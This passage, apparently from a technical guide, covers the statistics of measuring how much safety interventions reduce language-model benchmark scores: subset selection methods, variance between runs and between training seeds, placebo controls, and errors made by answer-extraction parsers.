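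Because ReLE allocates questions separately for each model, the versions before and after a safety intervention could answer largely different questions, which would lose the benefit of pairing. A developer should use the same allocation for both versions. The relevant Sₕ is then the standard deviation of the *change* in marks, which is roughly the square root of the share of verdicts that change. A pilot on both versions can estimate it.

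### Subsets chosen to predict the full score

Public leaderboards hold question-by-question results for hundreds of models, and these are highly redundant. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) collected the scores of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and found that two underlying components explain 90% of the variance. Scores in college and high-school chemistry, for example, are strongly correlated across models, so either one largely predicts the other.

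Two influential methods from 2024 exploit this. Anchor Points groups questions that drew similar patterns of responses from past models, tests new models on one question per group, and weights each answer by the size of its group. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) uses item response theory, a technique from school testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to predict the chance of a right answer. Its release includes 100-question subsets of several well-known benchmarks.

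Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They first fitted each method on a random three quarters of the models and used it to predict the scores of the rest. They then repeated the test, fitting on the weakest half of the models and predicting the scores of the strongest 30%. The errors below are average distances from the full score, in points.

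| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random subset | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random subset plus regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (its combined estimator) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
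| Corrected prediction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns how answers on the subset relate to the full score. It works very well when new models resemble old ones. On stronger models it is off by 11 points even with 200 questions, because the relationship it learned from older models no longer holds, and more answers from the new model don't correct it.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, is sturdier. It predicts the model's mark on every question, then uses the predictions only to adjust for an easy or hard draw:

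estimate = average mark on the questions asked + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the questions asked)

If the predictions are poor, the estimate stays close to the plain average. The tradeoff is that the gain is modest, and it shrinks to almost nothing at 200 questions on stronger models.

The averages reported by Zhang and colleagues support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that a random subset with twice the questions beats every method. A random subset of 100 questions has an error of 3.3 points, while the regression has an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions. The two have equal errors when the random subset has 200 questions and the regression uses 100.

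Random subsets have their own weakness, which average errors hide. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, show that most random subsets give small errors and a few give much larger ones. Models tend to miss the same questions, so an unusually easy draw raises all their scores together. For a large group of models, the standard deviation of this shared shift is about

standard error of one score × √ρ

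where ρ is the average correlation between two models' marks. Wang's rule of thumb implies a ρ of about 0.5. With 171 questions at 65% accuracy, the shared shift then has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and about one draw in twenty would move the group's average score by more than five points. Adding more models to the comparison does not help, since they all share the shift.

Their remedy, BestRand, works as follows:

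1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the subset wanted.
2. Run five "probe" models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 candidate subsets from the pool.
4. Keep the candidate on which the probes' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool, and run every other model on that subset alone.

On 44 text benchmarks, BestRand's average error was 3.9 points when it kept 5% of the questions, compared with 4.6 for a plain random draw. At 20%, the errors were 1.7 and 2.1 points. Averaged over all 70 benchmarks tested and three competing methods, BestRand halved both the chance of an error as bad as the worst 30% of random draws and the chance of an error worse than the random average.

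Ling and colleagues also tested models that differed in score range, family or release date from those used to build the subset. The average error was 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for a random draw, 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.1 for Anchor Points, and every method that learned from past records did worse than the random draw. tinyBenchmarks did worse in these tests than in Zhang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that the main experiments gave each method only five past models to learn from, and such methods improve with more.

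BestRand probably does little to improve estimates of how much a safety intervention lowers a model's score. It mainly reduces the shared shift, which raises or lowers the "before" and "after" scores together and so mostly cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other. Ling and colleagues measured errors in scores but didn't test errors in the differences between them.

Some methods skip whole benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. Their system, BenchPress, uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.8 points for newly released models. They describe the aim as estimating roughly what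 a model would score, which is enough for deciding whether to run a benchmark.

In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) predict scores from just one question per task by comparing the text of a model's answers with stored answers from other models. This reduced the average error from 29 points to 14 on one suite of 18 tasks. With eight questions per task, simply averaging the scores gave an error of 9 points, the prediction gave 11, and a combination of methods gave 7. Such estimates may be useful for placing an unknown model, but their errors are several times larger than most score losses from safety interventions that anyone would want to measure.

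### Models that no longer make ordinary mistakes

All these methods depend on new models making the same kinds of mistakes as old ones, which a steered or safety-tuned model may not do. If such a model starts refusing chemistry questions while its mathematics score stays the same, a chemistry score predicted from its mathematics score will be that of an ordinary model.

No published study seems to have tested a selected subset on steered models, or on the same models before and after safety training. The nearest evidence comes from *tinyBenchmarks*, which tested subsets on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance. As its researchers expected, subsets chosen from past models' right and wrong answers predicted MMLU scores less accurately for these models. Accuracy fell less when subsets were selected by item response theory. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that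 the error of almost every method grew as a model's pattern of right and wrong answers became less like those of the models studied. The error of the plain random average showed no such trend.

These methods might miss damage because of how they choose questions. One method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) selects mostly questions of medium difficulty, which separate ordinary models well. Questions that nearly every model answers correctly do little to separate them, but failures on those questions could be the clearest sign that an intervention has damaged a model.

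Unequal weights can also make a subset's estimates less precise. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that when Anchor Points selects 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the largest 10% of its groups contain half of the benchmark. Each of the 100 questions representing those groups therefore counts for half a percentage point of the score on average, five times its weight in a plain average. If a modified model's mistakes no longer follow the groups, the 1,000 questions give no more precision than about 360 equally weighted ones.

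A selected subset could still measure a mild, general loss of ability quite well. A safety-tuned model is closely related to the original, and any bias that affects both equally cancels in the difference between their scores. Yauney and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation between different models. With 100 MMLU-Pro questions, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling did, but ranked pairs of models more reliably, because its errors were consistent from model to model. This reasoning fails if an intervention changes *which* questions the model gets wrong, and a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

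Anyone with full question-by-question results from before and after safety training could easily check how closely a published subset recovers the true difference. Until someone does, a random subset is the safer choice.

### Ranking models and measuring a change

Researchers often judge a small subset by how well it ranks models. Jin and colleagues repeatedly drew half of their 899 questions, stratified by discipline, and the best model stayed first in 94% of draws. The order of the top ten had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the full order, so on average only two or three of the 45 pairs swapped places. Some of this agreement is built in, because each half is also part of the full set. But they warn that even the full set cannot resolve gaps below about two points.

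These findings are compatible because the top ten models span 14 points. Most pairs are far enough apart that a rough measurement ranks them correctly, and the swaps occur mainly between models with similar scores. A model's scores before and after a mild safety intervention are always close, so that comparison is prone to the same error.

Many published success rates also allow errors larger than a typical safety cost. BenchPress preserves 92.1% of pairwise rankings with a five-point margin on the true scores, and a two-point change is well within that margin. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) preserves the ranking of every model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with one twenty-fifth of the questions, if shifts of up to 5% in rank are ignored.

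For each subset size, Yauney and colleagues found the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, this minimum gap was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, no method with ten questions correctly ranked models two points apart more than 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. From about 250 questions, random sampling did about as well as the specialised methods, and the minimum gap was two points or less.

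Similar models were harder to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within five points of each other, too close for any method to order reliably with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably order only models at least two points apart.

Putting two scores in the right order takes far fewer questions than showing that the difference between them is significant. For a two-point loss at 66% accuracy, about 400 questions are enough to get the order right 80% of the time, because the true gap needs to be only 0.84 standard errors. To find a significant loss 80% of the time, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes 4,400 questions.

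The lower standard is reasonable when a developer has to pick one of two models and either would be acceptable. It is poorly suited to measuring how much a safety intervention reduces performance, because the true change may be zero. If an intervention had no effect, the modified model would still rank below the original about half the time, apart from exact ties.

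## Variation between runs and between retrained models

A model's score can change even when the questions stay the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the same tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and by up to 13 on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, an easier US competition.

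The paper calls this 15-point variation a standard deviation, but if answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs, that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be near 4 points.

Many claimed improvements are no larger than this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models that developers had trained further by rewarding right answers. All the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the range of scores that the original model produced without that training. Variation of this size could also conceal a real drop of a few points from a safety intervention, or produce an apparent drop when the intervention had no effect.

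### Why repeated runs differ

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how it picks. At 1 the software follows the model's probabilities, at lower values it favours likely words more strongly, and at 0 it always picks the most likely word. Suppose that after "48 × 3.50 =" in the baker question, the model assigns 95% to "168" and 5% to "158". At temperature 1, about one run in twenty will go wrong at this step, and a long solution contains many such steps.

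Hardware adds smaller differences. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors can order their sums differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they handle in one batch. When two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may change.

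Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart for one model and 6 for another. If these scores were averages over ten runs, their default, random word choice would usually explain a gap of only about three points. The runs before and after a safety intervention should therefore use the same machines and settings.

### Splitting the variance

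Write pᵢ for the probability that a model answers question i correctly, and p for the average of pᵢ over all questions. The variance of a single mark splits exactly in two:

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² [questions] + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [answers]

The first part of the variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the model's answers to the same question vary. Averaging K answers to each question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

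A hypothetical model always gets half of the questions right, always gets a fifth wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the rest right. Its accuracy is 65% and its total variance per question is 0.2275, of which 0.1525 comes from differences between questions and 0.075 from randomness in the answers. Over repeated runs of the same 100-question test, its score has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With new questions each time, the standard deviation would be 4.8 points.

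The balance is different in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels the difficulty that both versions share, but the luck in the two sets of answers adds up:

paired variance = variance of the change in pᵢ [questions] + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) before + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) after [answers]

If a safety intervention doesn't change the example model's abilities, the first term is zero and the answers contribute 0.15. The measured change on 100 questions then has a standard error of 3.9 points, which comes entirely from inconsistent answers. Sampling eight answers per question would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

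On each benchmark, Wang calculated the paired variance for every pair of models whose scores were within five standard errors of each other. Where several answers per question were available, Wang split this variance into the part from the questions and the part from the answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the answers usually contributed more than the questions. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers.

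The imbalance was greater for two versions of a coding model trained from the same saved weights. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from variation in the answers. Averaging each version's scores over five successive stages of training raised the difference between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. A safety-tuned model is also closely related to its original, so averaging should help when comparing those two as well.

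For two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, Wang also gives figures with averaging:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

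Averaging alone leaves a large error from the choice of questions, which pairing reduces, but pairing alone leaves a large error from random variation in the answers. Even with both remedies, the minimum detectable change is about 3 to 6 points.

### How many answers to pay for

With n questions and K answers to each from both versions of a model,

standard error of the change = √((Q + A/K)/n)

where Q and A are the question and answer parts of the paired variance. Asking a new question reduces the error from both parts, while repeating an old one reduces only the error from the answers. An evaluator with unused questions should ask those first. Suppose a developer can afford 1,368 written answers from each version of a model with 66% accuracy, and A is four times Q, roughly as on MATH500. Eight answers to each of 171 MMLU questions give a standard error of 2.0 points, and one answer to each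 of 1,368 questions gives 1.3.

Repeats become worthwhile on short benchmarks such as AIME and GPQA Diamond, once the evaluator has run every question. This table shows how much of the single-answer standard error remains:

| Answers per question | A equal to Q | A four times Q (as on MATH500) | A 36 times Q (as for the two coding models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 79% | 63% | 52% |
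| 8 | 75% | 55% | 39% |
| 16 | 73% | 50% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 45% | 16% |

In the middle column, eight answers nearly halve the error, and another eight remove only a tenth of the remaining error. Four to eight answers is a sensible default, with more for closely related models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as short as AIME.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on four 30-question mathematics competitions, taking eight answers to each question, and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds. Scores on a single competition still varied by between 1.2 and 6.7 points, while the average over all four varied by only about 1.4 points for each model. These results are close to the predictions of Wang's model of question difficulty. For an accuracy of 35%, it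 predicts a standard deviation between runs of about 6 points for 30 questions answered once, 2 points with eight answers to each question, and 1 point for the average of four such tests.

When a model answers each of 30 questions eight times, the evaluator should average the marks on each question before computing a standard error. Treating the 240 marks as independent would make the standard error too small, because the sample still contains only 30 questions.

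The marks on individual questions also give the best estimate of the answer part. Some researchers run a test several times and take the standard deviation of the totals, which is very imprecise with few runs. In Wang's example of five runs through 100 coin-flip questions, averaging the variance within each question gives an estimate with about 500 times less variance than one based on the totals. To estimate the question part, evaluators must subtract A/K from the variance of the question averages, because chance still affects those averages. Without that step, estimates on MATH500 from five answers per question were off by about 70%.

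Averaging enough answers makes even a consistent fall from 61% to 60% statistically significant, so the developer has to decide separately how large a loss matters. The average can also fall because a model has become less consistent. Wang points out that a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and one with a 60% chance would both approach 100% if they answered many times and submitted their most common answer. Users who see only one answer would still be worse off with the 60% model.

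### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Repeated runs at temperature zero are nearly identical, but the score still depends partly on chance, because a tiny change to the weights can change the model's answer to a question. If the model gives "168" and "158" nearly equal probability, fine-tuning can switch its answer and change the mark while barely changing the probabilities. Rerunning the test gives the same result, so the evaluator cannot remove this noise by averaging over repeated runs.

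Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of understanding short programs, fit this account. At temperature 0.8, most of the paired variance came from variation among answers to the same question. At 0.2, most came from differences between questions, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature moved variance into the part that repeated sampling cannot reduce. Wang notes that total variance departs from its usual pattern for chain-of-thought answers at low temperature, and that more data is needed.

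Fixing the random seed can reproduce a run of one exact model, but it doesn't remove random variation from a comparison with a modified model. The modified model assigns different probabilities to words, so the same random numbers can select different ones.

Temperature also affects test scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave more reproducible but lower scores, and that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues tested one model before and after training, and measured a gain of 1.4 points at a temperature of 0.6 but a loss of 3.9 points at 1.0. Some of that reversal may be chance, but a developer should measure a safety cost at the temperature that users will get.

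### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning is random too, because the seed sets the order of the training examples and, in some common methods, the starting values of newly added weights. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce different models, and adding evaluation questions or sampling more answers will not average out that difference.

Madaan and colleagues studied variation between training seeds in *Quantifying variance in evaluation benchmarks* (2024), and some researchers use this variation to judge whether a difference is real. Wang objects that it can't replace sampling error, because every retrained model answers the same questions. It can also include real differences in ability, since an unlucky seed can make training fail. Wang compared pairs of models trained with different seeds and found significant differences more often than expected by chance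 on Natural Questions, a test built from search queries, and less often than expected on HellaSwag.

The effect can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and tested it at temperature zero on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They spent several weeks and built five more training datasets trying to fix an apparent lack of improvement. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed:

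| Seed | Score | Score on logic | Missing answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that they had been interpreting, and more than twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error they quote for a test of this size.

Much of the gap may not reflect reasoning ability. If the score weights its three subjects equally, logic accounts for about six points of the gap. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it labelled "true" from 85% to 17%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. They interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, which may have lowered its score further.

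The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two recipes, they estimate

seeds per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/difference)²

This gives about 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. These estimates are rough because, with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The 6.3-point effect could therefore need anywhere from 3 seeds to about 400. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two scores near 76% and one near 69% could mean that runs occasionally fail.

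One accuracy effect did persist. Models trained on reasoning examples alone scored 6.9 points higher than models trained with a two-stage recipe. Across the 15 separately trained models, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the models were otherwise comparable. But the training data had changed between versions, so they were not entirely comparable. A test that compared models only within the same data version had too few models to be conclusive (p = 0.125).

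Retraining does not always make this much difference. Li and colleagues trained two models in several ways, using three seeds for each. In the four versions that differed only in which part of an answer the training covered, the average competition score varied by 0.9 to 3.9 points across seeds. When they kept those trained models fixed and changed only the seed for generating answers, it varied by 1.1 to 3.0 points. Most of the variation between retrained models could therefore come from randomness in generating the answers. Their training was also much shorter, with 6,400 generated solutions per run, compared with about 60,000 examples for the Greek model.

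### Controls for a safety intervention

A developer who only wants to know whether one particular model got worse doesn't need to retrain it. If the developer sells the model from seed 43, users get the lower-scoring model whatever caused the drop. Retraining matters for claims about a method, such as "refusal training lowers scores by five points".

Repeating the safety training with several seeds and reporting the cost each time directly controls for training-seed variation. The original model stays the same, so this variation affects only one side of the comparison, and the required number of runs is half what the formula above gives. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point cost takes about 6 runs and detecting a 3.2-point cost takes about 20, or slightly more because the formula underestimates the requirement when there are few runs.

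Whether a developer can practically retrain a model several times depends on the method. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues report that a short run takes 0.66 GPU-hours with their main training method and 114 with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Six runs would take about 4 GPU-hours with their main method and nearly 700 with reinforcement learning.

Repeated training shows how much the capability loss varies, but not whether the safety content caused it, because any fine-tuning changes the weights and may reduce capability. To isolate the effect of the safety content, a developer can train placebo models with the same number of updates, the same learning rate and examples of similar length, but replace the refusals with ordinary answers to harmless requests. If the placebo models lose four points on average and the safety-tuned models lose five, the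 safety content accounts for about one point. Scores in both groups vary with the training seed, so the comparison needs the full number of runs from the formula.

Researchers use similar controls in studies of capability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples rated highest for reasoning structure and another on the same number drawn at random. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, so careful selection gained almost nothing. When they later used reinforcement learning to repair the answer format, they ran a control with random rewards.

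Li and colleagues trained models to imitate a frozen copy of themselves whose prompt also contained a worked solution. As a control, they replaced that solution with one to an unrelated problem. When training covered up to 1,024 tokens of each answer, the average score over five models fell by 1.0 point with either solution, so the procedure seems to have caused the loss. With a limit of 256 tokens, scores rose by 0.9 points with matching solutions and fell by 0.7 with unrelated ones, which suggests that the solutions' content helped at that limit.

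Safety prompts and steering with a fixed vector don't need the retraining control, because neither changes the model's weights. Paired questions and repeated answers are enough to measure the effect of a particular prompt or vector. A placebo is still useful and takes little extra work. It can be a neutral prompt with the same number of words as the safety prompt, or a random vector with the same magnitude as the steering vector. Researchers often compute a steering vector from a sample of texts, and a different sample would give a slightly different vector. A claim about the steering method in general should therefore be based on several vectors computed from different samples.

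## How answers are extracted from chain-of-thought output

More questions and repeated runs don't help when software misreads a model's answer. Most programs look for the answer with regular expressions, which are patterns of characters to search for. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describe a typical procedure. Their prompt contains five worked examples from the same discipline and shows the model how to phrase its final answer. The program then follows three steps:

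1. Search for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, with or without brackets.
2. If that fails, search for "answer:" or "Answer:" followed by such a letter.
3. If that also fails, pick one of the question's options at random.

Step 1 correctly reads `The answer is (C)`, and step 2 catches `Answer: C`. But if the model bolds the letter, as in `The answer is **C**`, neither pattern matches, because the asterisks come between the words and the letter. The program then guesses, with about an 11% chance of being right, rather than 10%, because 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have fewer than ten options. The patterns can also pick up the wrong letter. For example, step 1 returns B for `The answer is Boyle's law, option (C)`.

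The LM Evaluation Harness, the toolkit that Biderman and colleagues maintain, marks GSM8K outputs under two rules and reports both scores. In its chain-of-thought version, strict matching accepts only a number that comes right after "The answer is", the phrase that ends each worked example in the prompt. Flexible matching takes the last number anywhere in the text. The table applies both rules to invented outputs for the baker question, whose correct answer is 540.

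| Problem | Output | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer line | `108 a day for 5 days makes 540.` | nothing | 540 |
| Different wording | `Final result: 540` | nothing | 540 |
| Invented next question | `The answer is 540. Next problem: Tom has 12 roses and sells 5. The answer is 7.` | 540 | 7 |
| Last number isn't the answer | `The answer is 540. That is 108 a day.` | 540 | 108 |
| Decimal comma | `The answer is 540,00.` | 54000 | 54000 |
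| Cut off at the token limit | `48 × 3.50 = 168. 168 − 60 = 108. 108 ×` | nothing | 108 |

Neither rule is safer in general, because they fail on different outputs. A few-shot prompt is a series of solved problems, and the model may continue the series by inventing new questions. The harness stops the model when it writes "Q:", which introduces each example, but this doesn't catch a new problem with a different heading.

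Flexible matching extracts an intermediate result from the truncated output, so the results file shows a wrong answer where the model gave none. It can also mark a wrong answer as correct, as with `The answer is 530, not 540` when the correct answer is 540.

Comparing the two scores requires no extra model runs because both come from the same text. A wide gap means the model often departs from the expected wording or writes other numbers after its answer.

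### How extraction errors change a score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the share of its right answers that the marking program loses, and g the share of its wrong answers that the program credits. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

Suppose a stays at 70% and g doesn't change, but f rises from 2% to 15%. The expected score falls by 0.70 × 13, or 9.1 points, at any sample size, even though the model has lost no ability. That drop is nearly as large as the smallest loss that a 171-question subset can reliably detect.

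The formula can also be written as g + a(1 − f − g). If f and g are the same for both versions of a model, extraction errors only shrink the measured change. With f at 15% and g at 2%, a true ten-point loss shows up as 8.3 points.

### What to do with unreadable answers

When a program finds no answer in an output, the evaluator can count the output as wrong, replace it with a random guess, or drop the question. Suppose 20% of outputs on a ten-option test are unreadable and 70% of the rest are right. Counting the unreadable outputs as wrong gives a score of 56%, guessing gives 58% because a tenth of the guesses succeed, and dropping the questions gives 70%. These scores differ by up to 14 points, so a developer who changed methods between the runs before and after a safety intervention could falsely show a large drop in performance or hide a real one.

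The model's true accuracy may differ from all of these scores. It would be 76% if all the unreadable outputs contained right answers and 56% if none did.

Dropping questions with unreadable outputs gives an accurate score only if the model would do as well on them as on the rest. This is unlikely if the outputs are unreadable because the model ran out of tokens, since hard questions usually take more tokens. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are unreadable. If it gets 70% of the other questions right and would have got 40% of the dropped ones right, its true accuracy is 64%, and dropping questions overstates it by six points. Dropping questions can also prevent a paired comparison. If the modified model's outputs are unreadable on 20% of questions and the original's on 2%, their scores come from different sets of questions unless the evaluator removes each dropped question from both.

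Random guessing makes extraction failures harder to see because every question still gets an answer letter. It also adds noise. If 20% of the answers to 171 questions are unreadable, guessing alone makes the score vary with a standard deviation of about one point.

Counting unreadable outputs as wrong is the best default because it is repeatable and matches what happens in a product whose software needs answers in a fixed format. However, this method does not distinguish formatting failures from a lack of knowledge, so it can even push a multiple-choice score below chance level. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of unreadable outputs, as Bhandari and Wade did.

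### How much parsers get wrong

Extraction errors on common benchmarks can be far larger than the costs of most safety interventions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 openly available models on 15 tests of multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics. They gave the models no worked examples, asked them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, and cut them off at 2,048 tokens. They marked every output with both a parser that looked for that line and a large language model that compared the output with the answer key. To check the second method, 11 people made 3,212 judgements on a sample of outputs, and they agreed with the second method's marks 97.5% of the time.

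The parser's error rate varied widely between models. On GSM8K, it found no answer in 25.4% of outputs from Llama-3 70B, which lowered that model's score by 24.1 points. For the smaller Llama-3 8B, the figures were 1.2% and 0.5 points. The parser's errors therefore made the larger model look much worse at arithmetic than it was.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also separated cases where the parser found no answer from cases where it found a string that didn't match the key. Mismatches caused most of the scoring error on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the parser failed to find an answer in only 0.1% of Qwen-3 32B's outputs, yet it understated the model's score by 27.9 points. Many mismatches came from wordy answers. For example, a parser that takes everything after "Final answer:" might extract "C) Boyle's law" and compare it with "C".

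This weakens the advice to report unreadable outputs. The failure rate leaves out right answers that the program extracted and then rejected, so even a rate of 0.1% doesn't show that few right answers were lost. The failure rate can also exaggerate the problem. The parser found no answer in half of Apertus 8B's outputs on AIME 2024, but this didn't lower the model's score, because it hadn't solved any of those problems. An evaluator needs to know f, the share of *right* answers lost, and can estimate it only by reading outputs or marking them in another way.

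On average across the six multiple-choice tests, the parser moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places among the 36 models. On GPQA, it fell 26 places. Gemma-3 4B rose six places on average, although its own score hardly changed.

These numbers describe one prompt and one set of matching rules, and a parser with better fallbacks would have recovered some of the lost answers. But a second comparison, with different rules, found errors of similar size. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and collected answers from three other models. They marked all 1,200 answers with a parser, with a panel of three large language models, and by hand. Two of the benchmarks gave these scores:

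| Benchmark | Model | Parser | Model panel | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Assuming the parser marked no wrong answers as correct, it missed 38% of Llama's correct answers on GSM8K and 12% of Gemma's. The two models' scores differed by one point when humans marked the answers and by 25 points when the parser did. The report attributes such errors to formatting differences, such as bold, italic or boxed text.

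On MMLU, the parser ranked Gemma above Qwen, while the panel and the human marker ranked Qwen higher. A five-point lead on 100 questions doesn't establish which model is better at MMLU. But sampling error can't explain the disagreement, because every method marked the same answers.

Number formats can cause equally large errors. On MGSM, the set of translated arithmetic problems, models often appear to do worse in other languages than in English. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this gap to mistranslated questions and to a popular parser published on Kaggle, a data-science website. The parser looks for the word for "Answer" in the relevant language, deletes all commas, takes the last number, and removes any zeros at the end of a decimal. French writers use a comma as the decimal mark, so the parser turns "540,00" into 54000. German writers often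 use a full stop to separate thousands, so it turns "5.400" into 5.4.

Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement parser that takes the last number in the whole response, drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, and converts Bengali numerals to the digits 0 to 9. With the questions unchanged, the new parser raised Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%. GPT-5's French score rose from 80% to 90%, and correcting the questions as well brought it to 98.4%.

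The old parser did not affect every model. DeepSeek V3 scored 91.2% in French with either parser, so its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 11.2 points to 1.2 when only the parser changed. Peter and colleagues warn that their replacement may not suit other tasks. It relies on MGSM's answers all being whole numbers, and it would still take 108 from `The answer is 540. That is 108 a day.`

### Missing answers and wrong answers

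A better parser can't recover an answer the model never reached. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded whether each output stopped at the token limit and whether it contained a readable final answer before grading the answer. They tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Qwen's 450 mathematics outputs (10.9%) and 5 of DeepSeek's 300 (1.7%) stopped without a final answer. None of the science outputs did. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished outputs reached an answer, and three were right. Counting unfinished outputs as wrong therefore understated DeepSeek's accuracy by about one percentage point, and dropping them would have required assuming that they were no harder than the rest.

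The effect can be much larger for models that write at length. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) found that a 1,024-token limit cut reasoning accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks from 72% to 44%. The paper's extraction program looks first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks and other formatting, and finally applies task-specific rules. The paper reports a 98.7% success rate for this program, but no program can extract a final answer if the limit stops the model before it writes one.

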